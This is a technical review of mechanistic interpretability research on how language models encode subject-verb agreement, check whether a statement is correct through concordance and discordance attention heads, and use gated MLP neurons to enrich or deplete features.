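Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar number direction in Gemma 2B and tested whether it works across languages. They took the direction from English sentences and added it to the output of attention head L13H7 while the model processed Spanish ones. Singular verbs became plural, and subtracting the direction made plural verbs singular. In their example, the most likely words other than verbs stayed mostly the same, so the intervention didn't simply disrupt the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the model's preference for the correct Spanish verb but fully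 reversed it only for plural subjects.

Related evidence comes from BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) showed that manipulating a linear encoding of the subject's number predictably changes how well BERT conjugates the verb. According to the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the experiments located this encoding at the subject in early layers, across several positions in middle layers, and at the verb in later layers. The information moves in much the same order even though BERT has no causal mask.

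### Turning number into a verb form

Once the state at "cabinet" encodes that the subject is plural, the model still has to raise the logit of "are" above that of "is". In Gemma 2B, the MLPs in layers 13 to 16 make most of the direct contribution to that difference. Layer 13's MLP contributes mainly through neuron 2069, which is gated, so its activation can be positive or negative. When the subject is plural, the output of L13H7 makes the activation positive, and the neuron promotes "are" and "were". When the subject is singular, the activation is negative, and the neuron promotes "is", "has" and "was". The same neuron also promotes the correct forms of the Spanish verbs that Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested.

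Pythia-1b uses separate neurons for singular and plural subjects. One neuron in layer 14 has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones, while another in the same layer averages −0.05 after plural subjects and 1.67 after singular ones. At the noun, the amplifier neurons indicated the singular only by staying inactive, but near the output a neuron activates for it.

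Yao and colleagues' full circuit consists of the ten neurons at the subject, L13H7 and eight neurons in layers 14 and 15. Together they have a sufficiency of 83% and a necessity of 78%. Five of the eight late neurons oppose the correct verb, and averaging them out increases the contrast by about 25%. The researchers kept these five in the circuit because they wanted to describe what the model does, including the parts that make it worse at the task.

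Yao and colleagues found the circuit using prepositional phrases, but it also works when a relative clause comes between subject and verb. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that its circuits for the two constructions share more than 85% of their features. When an adverb comes just before the verb, as in prompts such as "The guard near the doctors often", the circuit's sufficiency falls to 42%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the late neurons may be specialised for predicting a verb immediately after a noun phrase.

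A component can change the verb even if the model doesn't normally rely on it to choose the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in layer 4 of Pythia-70m that strongly promotes plural verbs when they switch it on. But in ordinary text such as "The dogs that the woman sees", the feature depends on whether "woman" is singular or plural, so the model can't be using it to make the main verb agree with "dogs".

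### Earlier and weaker evidence from GPT-2

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 models with 6 to 48 layers in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021). They left the prompt unchanged and set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had if a singular subject had been plural, or vice versa. They then measured how far this moved the model towards the wrong verb form.

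The effect of the most influential 5% of neurons in each layer grew from layer to layer when the verb came directly after the subject. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effect peaked in layer 0 and again, more noticeably, in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has separate mechanisms for the two cases.

Part of the difference may follow from the architecture. When the subject is the last word of the prompt, the model predicts the verb from the subject's position, so neurons there can affect the verb even in the top layer. If another word intervenes, a change at the subject's position has to reach the last word through attention, and near the top few or no attention layers remain to carry it. This would account for the pattern if the changed neurons were those at the subject's position.

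The peak in layer 0 fits the idea that the first layer detects whether the noun is singular or plural. However, GPT-2 with random weights also had its largest effects in layer 0, though these may have been too small to be meaningful. Part of the first layer's advantage may therefore come simply from its closeness to the word that changed.

Finlayson and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small's attention heads in the same way and found no consistent pattern. The positive and negative effects nearly cancelled out, and the team thought the effects might be noise. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports that removing any one of the circuits it found in a GPT-2 model did little harm to agreement, perhaps because several layers compute the subject's number redundantly. The simple route through one head in Pythia-1b may therefore not be typical, and even in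 that model a second head, L15H2, carries some of the signal.

Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, found a candidate set of heads in GPT-2 Small. The simplest prompts contained a singular name such as "Alice", and the correct next word was a verb form like "walks" rather than "walk". A search that added one head at a time selected 12 of the model's 144 heads, spread over 7 of its 12 layers. With the other heads disrupted, the model was 65% accurate, compared with 70% for the intact model. The most influential head was in layer 11, the last layer, but two heads in layer 0, the first, were important in every version of the task.

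Africa warns that the search could have missed combinations of heads, that it left out the MLPs, and that some heads might only be attending to the first token or to a name. The simplest task also uses only singular subjects, so a head that always favoured verbs ending in "s" would do well without using the subject's number. For plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", a circuit of 23 heads was only 53% accurate, barely better than guessing, while the intact model reached 88%. The study gives little reason to think that the two heads in layer 0 specifically handle agreement.

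### The same heads in different languages

Ferrando and Costa-jussà compared two languages in one family of models. Gidi and colleagues extended the comparison to 29 languages and six models from five families: BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. In 24 of the languages, the verb changes with the subject in the forms they tested. It doesn't change in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. English is in between, adding an "s" only in the third person singular.

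The prompts were translations of "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", with different verbs and pronouns. The researchers patched each attention head separately and recorded its minimal-pair recovery. This gave them a map of important heads for each language in each model. They then calculated how well the maps of two languages correlated within the same model.

Among languages that conjugate verbs, the average correlation was 0.59. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the pair of forms compared, and was about 0.55 for "he" against "they", the contrast closest to "key" and "keys". The models therefore reuse many, but far from all, of the same heads across languages. The comparison ignores the direction of a head's effect, so a head that promotes the correct form in one language and suppresses it in another still counts as shared.

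Minimal-pair recovery cannot be calculated for Swedish, because the two verb forms are the same. To include such languages, Gidi and colleagues also measured how much patching raises the logit of the correct form alone. By that measure, two conjugating languages were much more alike than a conjugating and a non-conjugating one.

They also looked at where the 20 most important heads attend when the model predicts the ending. In conjugating languages, heads chosen by minimal-pair recovery placed an average of 0.288 of their attention on the pronoun. The average was 0.177 in non-conjugating languages, where the researchers had to choose the heads by the second measure. Using that measure for conjugating languages too gives 0.291, so the different selection methods don't explain the gap. Even in conjugating languages, more than two-thirds of these heads' attention goes to tokens other than the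 pronoun and the infinitive.

The results for English suggest that the grammatical task matters more than the language. In all six models, the map for English was more similar to those of conjugating languages when the comparison involved the third person singular, as in "I speak" and "he speaks", than when the verb stayed the same. The difference was largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1 and smallest in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

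Another possible explanation is noise. If "speak" is the correct verb form in both prompts, patching has little to restore, and the resulting map may be mostly noise. Noisy maps correlate poorly with any other map, including each other, which would fit the low similarity Gidi and colleagues found among the non-conjugating languages. Comparing each map with a second one made from different verbs in the same language would show how much of the difference is noise.

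We can't determine from this study how much early and late layers each contribute to agreement, because neither the main text nor the appendices give the depth of the top heads. Unlike the sentence about keys, its prompts have no noun between the subject and the verb. If the whole verb form is a single token, as "speaks" may be, the model predicts it at the pronoun's position, so information about the subject's number doesn't have to move to another position. Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they found may not work the same way in ordinary sentences, and that they did not examine the MLPs.

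### What the early layers leave to later ones

For a noun like "keys", the early layers turn the word's form into a plural signal and store it at the noun's position. They don't connect the noun to its verb. The model processes "keys" without any information about the words that follow, so the signal has to be usable however far away the verb is. Middle layers strengthen the signal and copy some of it to nearby words. An attention head in the last third of the layers usually contributes the most to moving it to the position where the model predicts the verb.

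An early head at "cabinet" could in principle attend directly to "keys". Perhaps the leading heads come so much later because the model must first identify "to the cabinet" as a phrase that only describes the keys, which may take several layers. None of these studies tests that explanation.

The early layers may have more work to do when a noun's form doesn't show whether it is singular or plural. Yao and colleagues used only nouns whose singular and plural forms are different single tokens. In "these sheep", the model has to get the number from "these", and when the tokenizer splits a plural noun, the model may have to combine the fragments first. In "Alice and Bob", both names are singular and only "and" makes the subject plural. Africa found a head in layer 1 of GPT-2 Small that attends strongly to "and", the kind of early attention the model would need to recognize such a subject as plural.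 But the circuit containing that head did little better than chance on plural subjects, so it is unclear whether the model uses the head for this purpose.

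## Attention heads that check whether a statement fits

A sentence can be grammatical but wrong, like "The color of a banana is red". Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku distinguishes correct statements from incorrect ones. They asked it to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", and it answered "Yes". When they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No".

The researchers found attention heads whose attention depends on whether a stated colour and a fruit go together. They had expected the model to retrieve the colour of bananas first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of that.

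### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Queries and keys are both linear functions of the residual stream, which makes the attention score bilinear: if the state at each position is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of what every pair of parts contributes. Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to write each state as a sum of features, plus a constant bias and an error term for whatever the features miss. Multiplying this out gives a sum of the kind that *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes in full:

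score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ wᵢⱼ + terms with the bias or the error

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query position, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key position, and wᵢⱼ is how strongly the head matches the two features. Leaving aside position encodings and rescaling, only the activations change from one text to another, because the match strengths come from the model's weights and the feature directions.

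Suppose a head compares "yellow" with "banana", and each state has two features. The numbers are invented.

| Query-side feature | Key-side feature | Match strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow (activation 2) | banana (activation 3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| yellow (2) | noun (1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| colour word (1) | banana (3) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| colour word (1) | noun (1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The score is 3.6. If the only other position available scores 1, the softmax puts 93% of the head's attention on "banana". If an equally active red feature replaces the yellow one, with a match strength of −0.4 with banana, and nothing else changes, the first contribution becomes −2.4, the score falls to −1.8, and "banana" gets about 6% of the attention.

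*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already split scores this way in a small model of the board game Othello. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead splits the query and key matrices into simple pieces and studies how pairs of pieces interact.

Such pairs explain more of some scores than of others. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that pick out the items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a mixed list. They isolated the directions for five categories by comparing keys that match the requested category with keys that don't. Swapping the components along those directions between a fruit and an animal moved much of the attention from one to the other, far more than swapping components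 along random directions did. Some of the attention didn't move, so the head also uses something that the five directions leave out.

### Concordance and discordance heads

Kamath and colleagues traced the answer "Yes" back to features for correct answers, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. They traced "No" back to features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a feature for discordant statements. Each of these features was active in only one of the two prompts.

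Both chains led back to the word "banana". The features there were mostly generic noun features, with some for bananas, and did not clearly explain why the same word produced "plausible" in one prompt and "discordant" in the other. The two prompts differed in which heads carried the information.

One set, the concordance heads, carried the signal in the yellow prompt. At the colour word, a yellow feature on the query side matched banana features on the key side and raised these heads' attention scores, while a red feature lowered them. In the other set, the discordance heads, yellow lowered the scores and red raised them. Concordance heads therefore attend to "banana" when the colour fits and write a signal for plausibility at the colour word, while discordance heads attend to it when the colour clashes and write a signal for discordance.

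The heads' own weights might link yellow to bananas specifically, or earlier layers might already have given the two words similar representations, so that the heads only need to test for similarity in general. Some evidence favours the second possibility. The eigenvalues of the matrix that combines a head's query and key weights tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. Roughly, this means that a concordance head scores highly when the same direction is present at both positions, whatever that direction represents, and a discordance head does the opposite.

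Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a similar reversal in a mid-layer head of the same Claude model. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say all five are in one country, although one is in another country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any other city. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar (average cosine similarity 0.17). After the head's query and key matrices transform them, their similarity is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for a country and foreign cities.

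If the concordance heads also work by similarity, the representation of "banana" must already share something with that of "yellow" by the time the heads run. The model has then, in a sense, retrieved the colour before the comparison, though not as a separate step that the researchers could see, so their failure to find a retrieved "yellow" doesn't rule this out.

### Swapping the colour that the heads receive

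To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues changed only the query-side input to these heads on the yellow prompt, turning one red feature up and one yellow feature down. The concordance heads then attended less from the colour word to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even at moderate intervention strengths. This is good evidence for the mechanism on this prompt, because changing the proposed cause changed both the attention and the answer as predicted.

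Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head could also flip the answer, and combining several heads strengthened the effect. Because the heads were amplified, this doesn't show that the model normally relies on a single head.

Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that all the checks must succeed for the statement to be accepted, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. For example, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from its size alone. But a larger initial lead for "No" over "Yes" would produce the same asymmetry, so testing this explanation requires examining what the individual heads respond to.

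### Checking a sum without adding

The same heads also responded to arithmetic. Haiku answered "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At "23", features for numbers separated by an interval of 5 were active on the query side. These features raised the concordance heads' score for attending to "5" and lowered their score for attending to "6", and had the reverse effect in the discordance heads.

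Kamath and colleagues saw no clear evidence that the model first computes the answer (23 or 24) and then compares it with the stated one. The model seems to recognise that 18 and 23 are 5 apart and check whether the number being added to 18 is 5. Recognising that gap is close to subtracting, so the model is still calculating in a sense, but it doesn't seem to do the addition that the question asks about.

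The study connects this result to earlier work on open models. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found what they call consistency heads. They gave four models short word problems, such as one in which Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, each with a worked solution containing an equation and a final answer. The models had to say whether the reasoning was valid. When the equation or the final answer contained a wrong number, accuracy ranged from about 60% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B to about 99% for its maths-trained version.

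Head 2 in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B (counting from 0) links digits in the equation's result to matching digits in the final answer. If the equation gives 16 and the final answer is 13, the head connects the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. Other heads respond to digits that differ, much like the discordance heads in Claude.

A model that only compares the equation's result with the final answer should miss an error that appears in both, as in "5 + 8 = 16", followed by the answer 16. All four models missed most such errors. Phi-3-Mini recognised them 41% of the time, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B about 12%, and Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B only 3%. Yet every model gave the right sum 100% of the time when completing the equation itself.

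The researchers then replaced the attention patterns of the consistency heads with patterns from prompts in which only the equation was wrong, and the models recognised many more of the repeated errors. But they also multiplied the replacement patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, so a head's weights no longer added up to 1. The result shows that these heads can control the verdict when their signal is unusually strong, but it is weaker evidence about their influence at normal strength.

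### Why a model might not use an answer it can compute

Bertolazzi and colleagues think the model computes the sum too late for the consistency heads to use it. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, linear probes could decode the correct sum only in layers above those heads. So they added the residual stream from layer 22, at the first digit of the equation's result, to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81%, and the model remained nearly as good at finding ordinary errors. The lower layers can evidently use the sum when it is available to them.

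The explanation doesn't fit all four models equally well. The same kind of transfer helped Llama-3.2-3B only modestly. In Phi-3-Mini, which recognised the most repeated errors, probes could partly decode the sum in the middle layers, as we would expect. But probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math, which recognised the fewest.

A model can also represent the correct answer internally and still write a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) decoded the correct result of three-digit additions from a model's hidden states even when the model gave a wrong one.

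Other models may actually compare a stated answer with a memorised one. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer transformer that does this. Given a subject and a stated attribute, such as the capital of France and "Paris", the layer adds a vector for the attribute it has memorised and subtracts one for the attribute in the text. If the two match, they cancel, so the total vector is shorter. The next step rescales the vector, which turns this difference in length into a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

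Attention in that toy model is the same for true and false statements, so the check depends on what the head copies, not on where it attends. Ravfogel and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and don't expect large models to work exactly this way. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examined a partial parallel in Gemma-2-2B-IT, heads that carry a signal for incorrect statements. These heads attend to much the same punctuation and formatting tokens whether the user's opinion is right or wrong, so the signal must already be in the values they copy. They probably pass on the result of an earlier check.

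### How early the checking happens

The consistency heads are in the lower to middle layers, but their depth varies a lot between models. The table lists the layers, counted from 0, that contain the heads Bertolazzi and colleagues used for patching.

| Model | Layers in model | Layers with consistency heads | Share of layers below them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 | 14–36% |
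| Phi-3-Mini | 32 | 10, 14, 16 | 31–50% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 12, 13 | 43–46% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 13 | 46% |

Only Llama has such heads clearly within the first third of its layers. In the two Qwen models, they are close to the middle.

Kamath and colleagues don't report the depth of the concordance and discordance heads, so their study doesn't by itself show that these heads are in Claude's first layers. We can't infer their depth from the table either, because it covers a different model and a different kind of task. A consistency head compares two numbers that are both in the text, while the banana question requires knowledge that the text doesn't contain, which could easily take more layers.

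In the arithmetic example, the feature at "23" for an interval of 5 presumably depends on the "18" before it. First-layer heads read only raw embeddings, so the heads that use this feature must be in a later layer.

In preliminary experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues on Llama 3 8B, a probe that separates true statements from false ones worked best at layer 11 of 32. If the probe detects truth rather than a side effect of the wording, the model has related the subject to the stated attribute about a third of the way through its layers.

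A study of Phi-2 seems to point to later layers. *In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) compared sentences such as "The baker near the school bakes bread" with versions that end in "sunlight". A classifier told the two apart reliably better than chance only in layers 18 to 30 of 32, with a peak AUROC of 0.723 at layer 22. But for each sentence, the classifier received only the average of all the activations at a layer, a single number. A signal along one direction could easily vanish in that average, so the classifier's failure in the lower layers is very weak evidence that they contain no such signal.

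### How far the Claude result reaches

The Claude result rests on a few prompts about a banana's colour and a sum. Kamath and colleagues say more work is needed to establish which properties these heads can check and what exactly they turn into a signal for correctness. Their method also loses information whenever the features fail to reconstruct part of the residual stream. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, they showed that heads attend to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't fully trace how 1945 got that mark because error terms obscured the input from other positions.

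A few prompts can also mislead researchers about what a head does. Luger and colleagues describe an early-layer head in Claude that other researchers had studied for its role in tracking line width. On ordinary text, it also attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" when the tokenizer splits the year 1776. Their head for foreign cities was harder to characterise. It behaved much less tidily on ordinary text than on the 185 test sentences, and some of the examples that activated it most had nothing to do with places.

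The name "concordance head" may therefore describe only part of what such a head does. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers a related method for the open model Qwen3-1.7B, so researchers can now look for similar heads outside Claude. Asking Qwen versions of the banana question about many objects and properties would show whether the same heads respond each time and which layers they are in.

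## Neurons that let a feature through only under a condition

The heads that match "yellow" with "banana" write a signal that depends on whether two words fit together. MLP neurons can also make a signal conditional, but only on what the state at one position already contains. Most recent open models, including Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen, have gated neurons in their MLPs, in which one property of the state controls how much of another gets through.

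### How the gate works

An ungated neuron has one input vector. A gated neuron has two, w_in and w_gate, as well as an output vector w_out. If x is the rescaled residual stream that enters the MLP, the neuron adds this to the stream:

Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x) × w_out

Swish(z) equals z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. The whole arrangement is called SwiGLU. Gemma models use GeGLU, which replaces Swish with a similar function called GELU.

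Suppose w_in·x is 1.5. If the gate input, w_gate·x, is 2, Swish gives 1.76 and the neuron adds 2.64 times its output vector. If the gate input is −3, Swish gives −0.14 and the neuron adds −0.21 times its output vector. The gate is then nearly closed, and the small signal that gets through has the opposite sign. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so a negative gate input reverses the signal but also shrinks it to at most about 28% of its original size.

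Because w_in·x can also be negative, there are four cases.

| Gate input | w_in·x | Multiple of w_out added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.64 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −2.64 |
| −3 | 1.5 | −0.21 |
| −3 | −1.5 | 0.21 |

The Gemma 2B neuron that promotes "are" after plural subjects and "is" after singular ones relies on the difference between positive and negative activations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so it adds "John" by subtracting its output vector.

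### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 gated models by the angles between each neuron's three vectors. The models have 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and come from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The researchers counted two vectors as aligned if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which gives six classes.

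| Cosine of w_in and w_out | w_gate aligned with w_out | w_gate not aligned with w_out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron detects a direction in the stream and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron reduces it. In the conditional versions, the gate reads a different direction. A proportional change neuron writes along the gate's direction, by an amount that depends on w_in·x. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction different from the two it reads.

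Only the absolute value of the cosine between w_gate and w_out matters. Reversing both w_in and w_out changes the sign of this cosine but leaves the neuron's behaviour the same, because the two minus signs cancel.

Gerstner and Schütze explain conditional enrichment with the word "review". Suppose w_in and w_out both point in the direction that represents "review" as the next word, and w_gate detects that the next word should be a verb. After "She agreed to", "review" might be among the model's candidates and the next word should be a verb, so the neuron would strengthen "review". After "She wrote a", "review" is a candidate again, but as a noun, so the gate stays nearly closed and the neuron leaves "review" almost unchanged.

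The neuron amplifies the state's existing component along "review", whether that component is positive or negative. When the model is predicting a verb and the state points away from "review", w_in·x is negative and the neuron pushes the state further away.

A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which Gerstner and Schütze call a relatively permissive cutoff. Two unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions would almost never have a cosine that high by chance. But at 0.5, only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the direction that the neuron reads, and the rest is perpendicular to it. This is why Gerstner and Schütze prefer "enrichment" to "increase". For example, a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" could fall into this class.

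### Where enrichment and depletion appear

In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, 25% of all neurons write along a direction that they read. More than 80% of those are conditional enrichment neurons, which therefore make up at least a fifth of the model's neurons. The share of neurons that write along a direction they read reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11 (counting from 0). In late layers, the share is lower, and the neurons that do this are often proportional change or depletion neurons. A separate cluster close to depletion appears in the last three layers.

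The other models show broadly the same pattern. In all 12, the median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early layers and negative by the last ones. Gerstner and Schütze link enrichment neurons to the feature engineering stage of the four-stage proposal, and depletion neurons to its residual sharpening stage.

The enrichment peak comes a little too late to count as strictly early. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the model lies below layer 7 and 39% lies below layer 11. The models differ most in the first layer. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in layer 0 are conditional enrichment neurons. The next layers have almost none, and the share rises again to about 25% per layer around layers 11 to 17 of 32. The OLMo models have many of these neurons from the first layer onward.

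The shift towards depletion is real but limited. Counts for OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, show that plain depletion neurons are rare.

| Class | Neurons in OLMo-7B | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.1% |

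A median below zero shows only that more than half of a layer's neurons write slightly against the direction they read. Most of them are not near the −0.5 cutoff. The clearest exception is layer 9 of 16 in OLMo-1B, where 17% of the neurons are conditional depletion neurons, though that layer is in the middle of the model, not at the end.

### Double checking

Gerstner and Schütze found that a gated neuron's w_gate and w_in vectors often test for the same thing in different ways, which they call double checking. This is surprising because the two vectors are almost at right angles in most gated neurons, so we might expect them to detect unrelated things, like "review" and "verb expected".

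This is possible because two vectors at right angles can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). If both input vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would activate strongly for any state with a large first coordinate, whatever its second coordinate. With (1, 0) as the gate and (0, 1) as w_in, a strong positive activation requires both coordinates to be positive. The neuron responds to a smaller range of states, so it can detect a concept more precisely. Gerstner and Schütze think this may be why conditional neurons are much more common than unconditional ones.

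One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of OLMo-7B that promotes "well". It activates most strongly on "Oh", in a text where ", well" comes next. Both input vectors indicate that "well" is already a candidate, so the gate tests for "well" again rather than for a separate condition such as a verb. The cosine between its gate and output vectors is 0.41, so the neuron would count as plain enrichment if the cutoff were 0.4 instead of 0.5.

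The "review" neuron is an idealised case, and many neurons in its class may not depend on a separate condition. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that their threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that conditional neurons often behave like unconditional ones.

Their six main examples all come from layers 28 to 31 of OLMo-7B, because they looked for neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens, and such neurons are mostly in the last layers. For early layers they offer only quick readings of the weights. One neuron in layer 4 activates on "Massachusetts". Its gate and output vectors resemble the input embeddings of "Massachusetts" and "Boston", and w_in resembles that of "Boston" (with the signs of w_in and w_out reversed). This neuron seems to add related information about a place. But they chose such neurons partly for activating on a particular name, so the examples are poor evidence about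 typical early neurons.

### What the weights predict and what the neuron does

The six classes depend only on the weights, so they describe what a neuron can do, but its behavior on a given text also depends on the states it receives. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) recorded how often each of the four sign combinations occurs for every neuron in OLMo-7B, using about 20 million tokens of text.

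One neuron in the last layer shows how much a neuron's behaviour can differ from what its weights suggest. Its output vector resembles the unembedding column for "again", and both of its input vectors point roughly the opposite way. Judged by its weights, it is a depletion neuron, meaning that if the state points away from "again", the neuron adds "again" and so reduces the direction it reads. Since its two input vectors are similar, w_gate·x and w_in·x should usually have the same sign.

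In 67.7% of cases, the gate was open and w_in·x was negative, so the neuron subtracted "again", most strongly before words such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". In another 17.3%, the gate input and w_in·x were both negative, which made the activation weakly positive. The largest of these activations occurred where "again" was a plausible next word, as after "once". In those cases the neuron strengthened a candidate that was already present, although it is classed as a depletion neuron by its weights.

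These double-negative activations never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's other activations ranged from −5.12 to 3.48. A tool that recorded only the largest values would have missed them. But they can carry a strong signal even through a nearly closed gate. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so an activation of 1.58 requires w_in·x to have a magnitude of at least 5.6. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also single out double-negative activations, which they use to restore a model's reasoning after sparsifying its neurons.

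In the recordings, the higher the cosine between a neuron's w_in and w_out, the less often its gate is open, a correlation Gerstner and Schütze describe as strong. An enrichment neuron therefore tends to be open at fewer positions than a depletion neuron. A layer in which half the neurons enrich may do much less enriching on any one token than that share suggests.

Weights can still be a useful guide. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's output vector into parts, each associated with a set of tokens. When they removed one part, its tokens appeared 87 to 90% less often in what the neuron promoted. When they removed a different part of the same neuron, those tokens appeared 14 to 24% more often. The parts thus had separate effects, as predicted from the weights. But a neuron can have several such parts, and a single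 cosine between its input and output summarises them all. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* similarly warns that one neuron can contribute to several features, in ways that depend on the context.

A late depletion neuron reduces a direction whatever its source, so it also cannot show by itself that the direction came from an early layer rather than the layer just below or the embedding of the current token. The direction might not even represent the concept that the neuron's weights suggest. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so their directions overlap, and Gerstner and Schütze suggest that a state may sometimes point away from "again" for reasons unrelated to the word. To show that a late component removes what an early one wrote, researchers have to trace the early component's output and find its negative in the late component's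 output, as they have done for some attention heads.

### Models without gates follow a different order

In GPT-2 and OPT, two older model families without gates, the neurons that work against their input appear early. In GPT-2, most of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze would call depletion neurons are in the earlier layers. Gerstner and Schütze take this result from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which compared the input and output vectors of neurons but did not explain the pattern.

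*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, looking only at whether each neuron was active. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large, varied collection of text. Many of the others responded to particular tokens or short sequences, and some of these suppressed the token that had activated them. These neurons may not meet the definition of depletion, because the method doesn't compare weights, but their effect is similar.

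These models differ from Llama in much more than the gate, including their older training data and learned absolute positions. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) provide a better comparison in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*. They trained ungated models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters on recent web text, using the same rotary position scheme as Llama. In the largest model, 83% of neurons wrote against the direction they read, compared with half before training. In models with 4 to 12 layers, almost none of the early neurons reinforced what they read, while a quarter to a half of the neurons in the later half of the layers did. So neither old data nor absolute positions can fully explain why ungated models suppress what they read in early layers.

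When Oh and colleagues reversed the output vectors of these opposing neurons, the model's predictions shifted towards common tokens. The effect is mostly indirect. Only about one neuron in twelve changed the next-token logits by more than a set threshold, and most of those were in the last quarter of the layers. For most of the rest, neurons in later layers responded to their output.

OLMo-1B, a gated model that both studies include, complicates the contrast with gated models. Gerstner and Schütze found the usual order in it, with enrichment first and depletion last. But Oh and colleagues looked at the sixteen neurons in each layer with the strongest relationship between input and output, and in nearly every layer, most of these neurons had outputs that opposed their inputs. The outputs reinforced the inputs only in the last layer.

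The two studies define what a neuron reads differently. Gerstner and Schütze use the weight vector w_in. Oh and colleagues use the change in the state that would most increase the neuron's activation, averaged over a sample of text. For a gated neuron with g = w_gate·x, that direction is

Swish(g) × w_in + Swish′(g) × (w_in·x) × w_gate

where Swish′ is the slope of Swish. If w_gate is at right angles to w_out, only the first term affects the comparison with the output. When the gate is slightly closed, Swish(g) is negative, and a neuron that would enrich its input with the gate open weakly opposes it instead.

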